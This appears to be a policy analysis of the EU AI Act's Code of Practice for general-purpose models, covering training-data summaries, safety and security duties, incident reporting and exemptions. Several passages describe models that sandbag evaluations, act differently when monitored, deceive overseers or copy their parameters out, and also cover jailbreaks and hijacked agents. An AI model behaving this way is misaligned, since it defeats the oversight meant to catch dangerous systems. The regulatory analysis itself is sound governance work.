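The Act, not the Code, requires providers to publish a summary of their training content using a compulsory template. For example, xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter but still has to publish summaries.

The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (European Commission, 2025) divides the summary into general information, data sources, and the handling of opt-outs and illegal content. Providers must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the market, on their website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further on data that changes the summary, they must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

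How much a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from:

- For public datasets, it names each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- For material it scraped itself, it names its crawlers and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
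- For data licensed from rightsholders, it discloses only that it has such licences and for what types of media. The rightsholders already know, because they signed the contracts.
- For other private datasets, it names the main ones only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- For synthetic data, which other AI models generate, it names those models if they are on the market.

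The Commission presents this as a balance between the interests of rightsholders and the protection of trade secrets. Providers do not have to reveal the proportions of their data that come from each source, and they report the total amount of text only by choosing one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of another.

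A large newspaper can probably learn from a properly completed summary whether a developer scraped its site, but a novelist with a small website probably cannot. No list of domains would reveal a pirated copy of her book in a private dataset. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary. The AI Office checks whether the provider has filled in the template correctly, not whether the training data included a particular work. Rightsholders still have to prove in court that a developer used their work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out.

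The digital rights group Open Future doubts that developers have much to keep secret. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Open Future, 2025) argues that the large developers all train on more or less the same public material, so their lists of domains would be nearly identical. This is plausible for most of the web, but less so for smaller, carefully chosen sources. Developers also compete on how they mix and clean their data, but the template already protects the mix. Their reluctance to disclose probably has more to do with fear of lawsuits than fear of competitors. The Law Society of Ireland warns that the disclosures may expose providers to legal claims.

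### The open-source exemption

Below the upper tier, providers that qualify for the open-source exemption do not have to complete the Form, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Form puts licences that restrict some uses, for instance on ethical grounds, in a separate, less permissive category. A company that publishes its model's parameters but forbids certain uses therefore cannot assume it is exempt.

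The exemption makes sense for much of the Form, because anyone can count a public model's parameters or test what it does. But it also leaves the AI Office without a ready record of how much electricity the training used and how the developer screened the data, which nobody can work out from the parameters.

### A 20-person company

Suppose a company with 20 employees trains a text model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × P × D, this takes about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the lower threshold. The company used public datasets, its own crawl of 8,000 websites and synthetic text from another developer's model. It sells access online, keeps the parameters private and signs the Code.

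The provider must complete every part of the Form, but it already has much of the information. The architecture, input limits and token count are in its training files, and its customers already receive an acceptable use policy and integration instructions. It enters the model's size as 7.0 × 10^9 parameters for the AI Office and ticks the range of 5 to 15 billion for downstream providers.

The company would probably have to calculate the energy figure. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training takes about 73,000 chip-hours. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, that is 73 megawatt-hours. If the company rents its chips and the cloud provider withholds information needed for an estimate, the company may enter "N/A" and explain what is missing. The Form also requires the computation for a sample task. Generating 100,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^15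 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token.

The written entries require more new work. The code for cleaning the data exists, but perhaps nobody has described it in prose. The engineers may have settled key design choices in conversation, and one of them then has to reconstruct the reasons in about 200 words.

For the public summary, the company names its main public datasets, its crawler and the model that produced its synthetic text. It also lists 400 domains, 5% of 8,000. If the crawler recorded how much text came from each site, a short script can produce the list. If the engineers merged all the text and discarded the web addresses, they may have to process the crawl again. The Commission's allowance for lost or hard-to-retrieve records covers only models from before August 2025, so it is useful to plan for the summary before training.

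Most of the copyright chapter adds administrative work: the company needs a policy, a responsible employee, a complaints address and a public page about its crawler. The safeguard against infringing output also requires engineering. The company might remove duplicates from the training data, because models tend to memorise passages that recur often in it, or add a filter that blocks long copied passages. This safeguard is probably the company's largest substantive burden under the two chapters.

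If the company released the model under a genuine open-source licence, it would not have to complete the Form. It would still need the list of domains, the copyright policy and the output safeguard, which together are harder work than the Form.

### Is the Form worth filling in?

For a small model, the Form does little to prevent catastrophe. It has no entry for test results or known failures. Providers of models with systemic risk keep further records under the Safety and Security chapter.

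A few entries do have some value. The compute figure could reveal a provider that has passed the upper threshold without notifying the Commission. If researchers find a hidden flaw in a popular model, the entry on earlier models helps identify other models built on it. If a model starts producing sexual images of real people, investigators would want to know how the company screened its data, and an account written at release is better evidence than one written after the scandal.

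But the public summary also covers earlier models and the removal of illegal content. Letting companies write those entries once and use them in both documents would save small providers some work and lose almost nothing.

The opposite complaint is that the Form gives downstream providers and the public too little information. This complaint is weaker for downstream providers, who automatically receive the entries meant for them and can request more. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for them. Still, a company that builds recruitment software would want to know what the developer did about biased training data, and that entry goes only to the authorities. The company can request it as necessary information, but the developer makes the initial decision about whether it is necessary.

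The complaint is correct as it applies to the public, because the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. Publication is feasible, since Mistral AI offers the model's documentation as a download on its *Mistral Large 3.0* page. Many of the entries for downstream providers could be published with little loss of confidentiality, because a company that sends the same information to thousands of customers can hardly expect it to stay secret.

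### What providers have published

For the first year, the large developers made little attempt at the public summary. Open Future found in December 2025 that OpenAI had described the training data for its GPT-5 models in one sentence, which mentioned public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google and Mistral had written somewhat more, but still fell far short of the template.

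*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model. The researchers scored each document against up to 242 criteria, weighted by importance, to produce marks for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In response to a question about the use of public data, Microsoft had written that it follows all laws on personal information.

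The marks measure legal compliance only approximately. Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional entries as mandatory to reward companies that disclosed more, and they could not check the summaries against the training data.

Enforcement powers seem to have had an effect. Five days after they began to apply in August, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the study's researchers work, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026). Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency* (AI Accountability Lab), now lists 80, and the lab has graded 64 of them.

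| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

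Some of the smallest organisations have the best grades, so lack of staff cannot explain the largest organisations' thin summaries. Some small developers do have an easier task, such as Bria AI, which also scores well. It trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data.

The Lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none. That number may be too high, because one summary can cover several models with identical training content. The list could also miss some models. Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers might present new models as updates of old ones, which don't need a summary until August 2027.

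The most serious gap in August was the missing list of domains. The Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Many said they had used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which makes it harder for website owners to block them. Later that month, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

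*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers annually, found that they disclosed the least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. Signatories of the Code scored above average, but this may be because companies that were already more open were more willing to sign.

The template has produced some new information. In its December 2025 documentation for Large 3, Mistral disclosed only that it had generated some training data synthetically. The summary for a smaller model in the same family, Mistral AI's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), names two of the models that generated such data, Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3. The names may interest researchers, but they do not help a publisher find out whether Mistral copied its articles.

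*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data transparency rules often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. Co-author Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair for the Code's Transparency chapter. The summaries support the paper's argument, since providers have completed many of the general descriptions but left out the list of domains, which many rightsholders would find most useful.

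## The final text: safety and security duties for the most advanced models

The Code's third chapter, on safety and security, mainly covers test results and known failures, which the Model Documentation Form leaves out. It applies only to models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups, set out its ten commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. If the 10^25 threshold keeps bringing in more companies, the chapter will apply to firms they did not have in mind.

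Commitments 2 to 6 form a loop. The company identifies the risks of its model, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it improves its safeguards or security and repeats the steps. It must complete this process before the model goes on the market and again when something important changes, although it can reuse earlier work that is still valid. The other commitments cover the related organisation and paperwork.

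| Commitment | What the company does | What it writes down | Who sees it | Main kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Decides in advance how it will assess and handle risks | The Framework, with a log of changes | AI Office, in full; sometimes the public, in summary | Administrative |
| 2. Risk identification | Lists the risks and works out how each could happen | The process and its results, in the Model Report | AI Office | Mixed |
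| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model, estimates the risks, and monitors the model after release | Methods, results and sample outputs, in the Model Report | AI Office | Substantive |
| 4. Acceptance | Compares the risks with its own criteria and decides whether to go ahead | Criteria in the Framework, reasons in the Model Report | AI Office | Substantive, if it delays or stops a release |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Builds safeguards against misuse and dangerous behaviour | The safeguards and their limits, in the Model Report | AI Office | Substantive |
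| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model's parameters from theft | A Security Goal and the measures taken, in the Model Report | AI Office | Substantive |
| 7. Model Report | Keeps the report on each model up to date | The Model Report | AI Office, in full; sometimes the public, in summary | Administrative |
| 8. Responsibility | Puts people in charge of risk and gives them staff, money and computing power | Who is responsible for what, in the Framework | AI Office | Mixed |
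| 9. Serious incidents | Looks for incidents, investigates them and responds | Initial, intermediate and final reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Mixed |
| 10. Records and publication | Keeps detailed records and publishes summaries where necessary | Records of the model, tests, safeguards and key decisions | AI Office on request; the public, for summaries | Administrative |

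Much of the paperwork is writing up the results of substantive work, such as tests. A company that skipped the tests would save a lot of money, but it would have almost nothing to put in its Model Report.

### The Framework

A company writes its Framework before it knows how the finished model will perform. The Framework sets out how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of risk would require, and whether outsiders, such as governments, have a say in its decisions. It also lists when the company will run quick tests during development, for instance after a certain amount of training or before staff get access to the model. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation.

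In the Framework, the company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, with the assumptions behind it. This is purely administrative work, but it is worth doing because it gives the AI Office time to find specialists before the model exists. Brundage feared that the Office could not keep this kind of information safe.

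Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the Framework, the company must review whether its rules are still adequate and whether it has followed them. The review must cover any times the company broke its own rules, and why. The chapter requires the company to give the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but not this review, so the Office would have to request it. Sending the review automatically would take almost no extra work, and the Office would learn more from it than from most of the Framework.

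### Identifying and analysing the risks

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes an attack much more destructive, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
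- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must also consider other risks, including those involving privacy, discrimination, the environment and concentration of power, but they only have to analyse the ones they conclude are systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes this as a compromise in the dispute over fundamental rights, which the mandatory list mentions only under manipulation.

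For each risk, the company develops scenarios, which determine what it needs to test. For example, a scenario might involve someone with basic laboratory training using the model to work out why an attempt to grow a pathogen failed. The company could test this with a human uplift study, which compares how well people solve realistic laboratory problems with and without the model. A multiple-choice biology exam would be much less informative. Human uplift studies need biologists, volunteers and several weeks, so they are among the more expensive parts of compliance.

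Evaluations must be rigorous enough for another team to reproduce, and they must draw out the model's full abilities. At a minimum, testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. If those people could retrain the model or connect it to other software, testers must do so too. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. The second draft would have measured testers' effort in engineering hours. The final text bases the standard on the skill of potential misusers instead, which is more sensible but harder for an outsider to check.

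According to the chapter, testers may need access to the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer) and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and outside evaluators should get the same access and time.

The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can express the estimate as a probability and a sum of money, or with a word such as "moderate".

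After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and, again with exceptions, give independent evaluators free access for further research. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules and don't cause harm, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This lets the public learn about a model's dangers without relying on the company's own summaries.

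### Who decides what is acceptable

In Measure 4.2, the chapter's most consequential promise, signatories agree to go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or a signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

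The signatory sets its own criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, it defines tiers of risk, described mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to make that judgment and why the approach is sound. It must then leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

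Suppose one company sets its next biology tier at the point where novices using the model can solve 40% of a set of difficult laboratory problems. In tests, they solve 33%. With a margin of ten percentage points, the figure becomes 43%, so the company treats the tier as reached and adds the safeguards its Framework prescribes. A second company sets its tier at 60% and releases an equally capable model without those safeguards. Both have followed the procedure, but whether they have complied depends on whether each can justify where it set the tier, and the AI Office can disagree with either.

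CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter much more rigorous than companies' practices at the time. It argues that fixing the criteria in advance prevents a company from raising its tolerance for risk just before a release. This is a real improvement, but a company can still amend its Framework at any time, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. An engineer who wanted to move the 40% line to 60% a week before launch would need a plausible reason and internal approval, but not the Office's permission. A rule that a looser limit could apply only to the next model would close most of this gap.

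Letting companies choose is defensible, since a regulator with no experience of testing a particular model would probably choose badly. It also avoids turning the Code into a licensing system. But, as Martino Lena argues, the AI Office then has to enforce definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare.

### Safeguards, security and responsibility

Safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking, where users word their requests to get around a model's refusals. The chapter lists possible safeguards, none of them compulsory, including filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and giving access first to vetted customers. A company must choose safeguards that suit how it releases the model, because a filter on its own servers cannot stop someone who has downloaded the parameters.

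The final text no longer prescribes the SL3 security level from the second draft. Instead, each signatory defines a Security Goal, in which it names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and hostile groups that do not work for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with existing hacking infrastructure, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The goal must cover foreign intelligence services only if the signatory expects them to attack, though it would be hard to argue that none of them wants a leading model.

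The security measures still include the second draft's encryption, device register and background checks, and the company must also check at least every six months who has access. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. Because the chapter treats the model itself as a possible insider, the company must also isolate it to reduce the risk of it copying itself out. These measures all impose substantive compliance costs, which continue until the company publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them.

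Assigning responsibility for risks costs less, because a large company may only have to rearrange existing jobs. The chapter describes one arrangement that counts as compliance if it suits the company's risks. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, who runs neither, monitors them, and an auditor reports to the board. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist.

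Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. One suggested sign of this is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. These surveys cost little and could reveal problems that never appear in test results, such as a safety team that has stopped objecting because nobody listens.

### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It includes the test results, how the testers obtained them, the safeguards and their weaknesses, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If its research has changed the wider risks, for example by making the model's chain of thought harder to follow, it must tell the AI Office that too.

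For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are enough to show what the test looked like, but they are unlikely to include rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming in 1% of runs, the chance that five random samples include an example is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With 300 samples, it is about 95%. The company must also include any run that materially helps to explain a risk, and the Office can request more samples. Still, the files already exist, so a higher minimum would add very little work and would make the Office less dependent on the company's choice of examples.

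The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Everyone else gets a summary at most.

In addition to the report, the company must keep more detailed records of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. It must also be able to show how it made its main decisions, but it need not collect that evidence in one place until the Office requests it, which saves staff from compiling files that may never be read.

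### From notification to incident: one model's timetable

Suppose a company learns on 4 January 2027 that a training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It has signed the Code, has no Framework yet, and plans to launch the model on 1 June.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | The company notifies the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold |
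| 15 February | It confirms its Framework, meaning that the responsible managers approve it | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before launch |
| 22 February | The AI Office has access to the full Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| March | The company looks for outside evaluators | A public call of 20 business days is the suggested example |
| Late April and May | Evaluators test the model | At least 20 business days for most tests |
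| 1 June | The model goes on the market, and the AI Office gets the Model Report | By the time of launch, though the Office may accept an interim report first |
| 8 September | The company discovers that someone has stolen the parameters | |
| 13 September | It sends an initial incident report | Five days after becoming aware |
| 11 October | It sends an intermediate report | Every four weeks while the incident is unresolved |
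| 1 November | It resolves the incident | |
| 1 December | It sends an updated Model Report, if it has not done so since launch | Every six months for its most capable models |
| 31 December | It sends the final incident report | 60 days after the incident ends |
| 1 June 2028 | It reviews its Framework | 12 months after launch |

The theft would probably also require an earlier update to the Model Report, because a stolen model no longer has the safeguards that made its risks acceptable. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its original reasoning, for example by giving the model new tools, it must finish the new assessment and update before the change reaches customers. The AI Office gets access to any updated report within five business days of its approval.

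The evaluation dates constrain the company most. It needs a nearly finished model by late April and cannot easily train it further in the following weeks, because the tests would then have been run on a different model. Testing earlier reduces the delay but leaves more time for the model to change afterwards.

Deadlines for an initial incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
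- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Companies have more time to report a death than a power cut. This makes sense if the deadlines reflect how quickly the authorities may need to act, since a failure in one grid can spread before officials respond. The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company could therefore avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents, so the chapter also requires signatories to search for them in sources such as news and police reports.

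The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, the model's role and the company's response. The full analysis of causes can wait until the final report. This sensibly limits the burden, because the engineers who could explain the cause are also trying to stop the damage.

Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. If a model tries to copy its parameters to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the company may have to reassess the model and update its Model Report, but it does not have to send the AI Office an incident report within five days. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that some future incidents may not be reportable either. A short notice of the most serious near misses would take an hour or two to write, and the Office could learn of a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

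### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

Many of these duties depend on a few flexible terms. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice. An "appropriate" measure is one that is "suitable and necessary" for its purpose, whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art or something newer. According to the chapter's introduction, an appropriate measure will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk, but evaluations must always be state of the art.

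These definitions can make a duty heavier without an amendment to the Code. Suppose researchers publish a better way to reveal abilities that a model hides during tests. An evaluation that was adequate in January may then be inadequate for the updated Model Report in July. The company has to learn the new method, pay for the computing time and perhaps repeat old tests. This protects the public from companies that keep using outdated tests. But smaller developers also have to keep up with methods invented by academics and the best-funded laboratories, although they can copy the published ones.

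The same terms can also lighten a duty. If a company shows that a cheap automated test is as informative as a three-week study, it can argue that the study is no longer necessary. The introduction expressly welcomes more efficient methods that are at least as safe. But best practice depends on what the companies accept. If they all stopped doing a certain kind of test because it delayed releases, the standard for best practice would fall too. The state of the art is a better safeguard because it includes research from outside the industry.

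*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research in which AI systems appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. A company may learn little about such a model even from the best available test. The safety margin is supposed to compensate by being larger when tests are less reliable, but the company also chooses the margin.

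Gardhouse and colleagues accept that flexible terms may help the rules adapt, but warn that companies will interpret them differently, which will complicate enforcement. Signatories that rely on a particular method to show compliance have to keep a record of why they chose it. This extra paperwork is justified here because without it the AI Office could not tell whether a signatory chose a method after careful thought or because it was convenient.

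### Does the chapter explain how to measure risk?

Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, complain that the rules specify what companies must measure but give no concrete method for measuring it. For instance, a company has to estimate how likely its model is to contribute to a biological attack, but the chapter does not explain how to convert a test score into a probability.

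Some of the wording they quote is not in the final Code, including a requirement for at least one tier at which the company considers the risk unacceptable. The final text makes their complaint stronger, because it requires only a tier that the model has not yet reached. A company could therefore define all its tiers without naming any level of ability at which it would stop.

A company could place the same model above or below a risk tier by choosing how to combine its test results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into the Code's four mandatory risks and evaluated 18 models. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers used the worst results instead of the average. The average is reasonable for general comparisons between models, but an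 attacker needs only one type of request that gets past the safeguards.

*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds a similar problem with biological risks. It reports that companies' evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Companies also concentrate on ordinary public releases and pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, in which approved users get a model on special terms.

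The drafters deliberately left out fixed measures. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* told participants not to expect performance indicators in the final version. Nobody has a reliable formula for turning test scores into the probability of a catastrophe. A compulsory formula would create a false impression of precision and give companies a reason to train their models to do well on the official tests.

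The chapter gives fairly practical instructions on who should test a model, with what access and for how long. Others have begun to add the detail it leaves out. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on this chapter. The sample, written for an imaginary developer, suggests that a competent team can turn the text into a working document. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on who counts as a suitable outside tester. The chairs wanted the Office to keep issuing guidance and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

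These replies largely answer the complaint that companies don't know what to do, but they don't solve the problem GovAI raised. If one company reports a "moderate" biological risk and another a "low" one, the AI Office cannot tell which model is more dangerous. A small set of common tests, reported in the same format alongside each company's own, would help. Many benchmarks run automatically, so this would cost far less than a human uplift study. Companies might still train for the common tests, so the Office should treat a good score as weak evidence of safety and a bad one as a reason to ask questions.

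### Rules for models in a world of agents

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system, with little human supervision. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law treats an agent as a system, not a model. A travel company that builds a booking agent on another company's model is therefore a downstream provider, and this chapter does not apply to it. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

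Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules for separate models and systems fit agents poorly, because the danger depends on an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into steep discounts. The losses were trivial, but nothing in any single sale would obviously have triggered a content filter.

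The same weakness matters more when someone hijacks an agent that gives financial or health advice. Each answer might look helpful while the agent gradually steers the user towards a harmful decision. Refusals and filters work best against a single dangerous request and are much less effective against a long series of harmless-looking steps. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that the chapter lists loss of control as a risk but includes few specific ways of controlling agents, such as emergency stops. Outside evaluations happen at intervals, so they may miss misuse that develops slowly.

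The chapter is better on testing. Evaluators must give the model tools and supporting software equivalent to those it will have in expected use, so a model that will control a browser has to control one in the tests. Gardhouse and colleagues call this approach comparatively comprehensive. If the company later gives the model more tools, it may have to assess the risks again. If it sells its own agents, such as the coding agents that the large developers offer, it must monitor the model inside them.

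There is also a practical case for putting many of the duties on the model's provider. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some safeguards are more reliable when built into the model than when added to each product that uses it. If one developer trains a model not to help with weapons, thousands of small companies do not have to solve the same problem separately.

The criticism is most convincing for agents that other companies build. A provider may see the requests that reach its model, but it usually cannot see what the agent then does in a customer's accounts or databases. If the travel company's agent empties somebody's bank account, the cause could be the model, a faulty payment tool or overly broad permissions, and the records may be split among several companies. Reasonable suspicion is enough for the provider to report an incident, but it may never hear that the incident happened.

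The chapter requires providers to tell downstream companies where they can report incidents, but it does not require those companies to report them. Providers could add that requirement to their contracts. A small company would then have to send an occasional email and preserve some logs, a modest burden compared with the evidence investigators would lose without those logs.

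## How the Code limits the burden it creates

The Safety and Security chapter contains about a dozen provisions that let companies do less. Some only spare a company from repeating work, but others mean that a test never happens or that nobody outside the company sees the results.

In questions and answers updated in July 2026, the European Commission maintains that the Code imposes no burden beyond the Act's. The Code also cannot reduce the Act's obligations, so a company that uses one of the Code's exemptions complies with the Code but must still satisfy Article 55 of the Act.

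### Proportionality and repeated work

The broadest relief is a principle in the chapter's introduction that the "degree of scrutiny" a company applies "should be proportionate to the systemic risks", particularly in the level of detail in documents and reports. A company could write forty pages on the cyber risks of a coding model and two on its powers of persuasion, which saves staff time and gives officials less to read. But the company has to guess how dangerous the model is before it decides how thoroughly to assess it. If it assumes a risk is low, tests lightly and finds little, the result is weak evidence that the assumption was right. The Code limits this problem by requiring companies to assess four named risks in every case, with state-of-the-art evaluations.

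Under the same principle, companies "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". If a company gives its model a spreadsheet tool in August, its three-week biology study from May probably still holds, and the company would learn almost nothing by repeating it. But a study can become outdated even when the model stays the same, for instance because attackers have found better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A company could list its reused results and their dates in about an hour, and the AI Office could use the list to see where the evidence is old.

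A few smaller provisions also remove duplicate paperwork. A Model Report can refer to information the Office already has, and one report can cover several models if their assessments only make sense together. A company can also cover several similar incidents in one incident report, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident.

Between full assessments, companies can run lighter tests that "need not adhere to Appendix 3", which sets the standards for rigorous evaluation. An automated set of questions might take an afternoon, while a full evaluation takes weeks. Allowing lighter tests probably improves safety, because a company can run a quick one after every stage of training and start a full assessment if the result is worrying. A good result is much weaker evidence, because nobody has tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. This hardly matters before launch, when the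 company has to do a full assessment anyway. After launch, a light test may be the only one an updated version gets for months, if the company decides that the update changed nothing important.

### Later reports and fewer publications

A company may deliver its Model Report "up to 15 business days" late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and describing any changes in the wider risks. It can send the test results, the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports later. For a model launched on 1 June 2027, the company could send these as late as 22 June.

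The company must finish its assessment before launch, so the delay postpones only the writing. This requirement is stricter than some earlier practice. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, Campos (2025) recalled that Google released Gemini 2.5 long before its system card, and that it was unclear whether the company had run the evaluations by then. Still, for three weeks the Office has the company's conclusions without the evidence, while the public uses the model. The results already exist, so attaching them unedited to the interim report would give the Office most of what it lacks for very little work.

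Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Because the full document already exists, this condition saves perhaps a few days of editing and legal review per model. It also protects companies from embarrassment. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft by a company that hosts open models, describes open exchange of evaluation results as indispensable to improving safety across the field. On that view, publication is nearly always "necessary", because outside researchers cannot find flaws in tests they don't know about.

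The AI Office cannot replace the whole research community, even if, as a company might argue, it sees everything. The chairs who drafted the chapter said in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition that the Office's safety unit needed to grow to 100 staff. The publication clause removes a check and reduces the burden too little to justify doing so.

### Similarly safe or safer models

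The most important exemption is for models that resemble one the company has already assessed. Campos gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model together, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can focus most of its compliance work on Opus.

Appendix 2 of the chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, sets out the comparison, which the company makes separately for each risk. The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

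- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about it. The chapter assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

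The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model. The company can ignore negligible errors and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference, for example in design or safeguards, that it could expect to increase the risk materially.

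The company must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

For each risk on which the new model qualifies, the company does not have to use external evaluators before launch or give outside researchers free access afterwards. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company also does not have to update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it.

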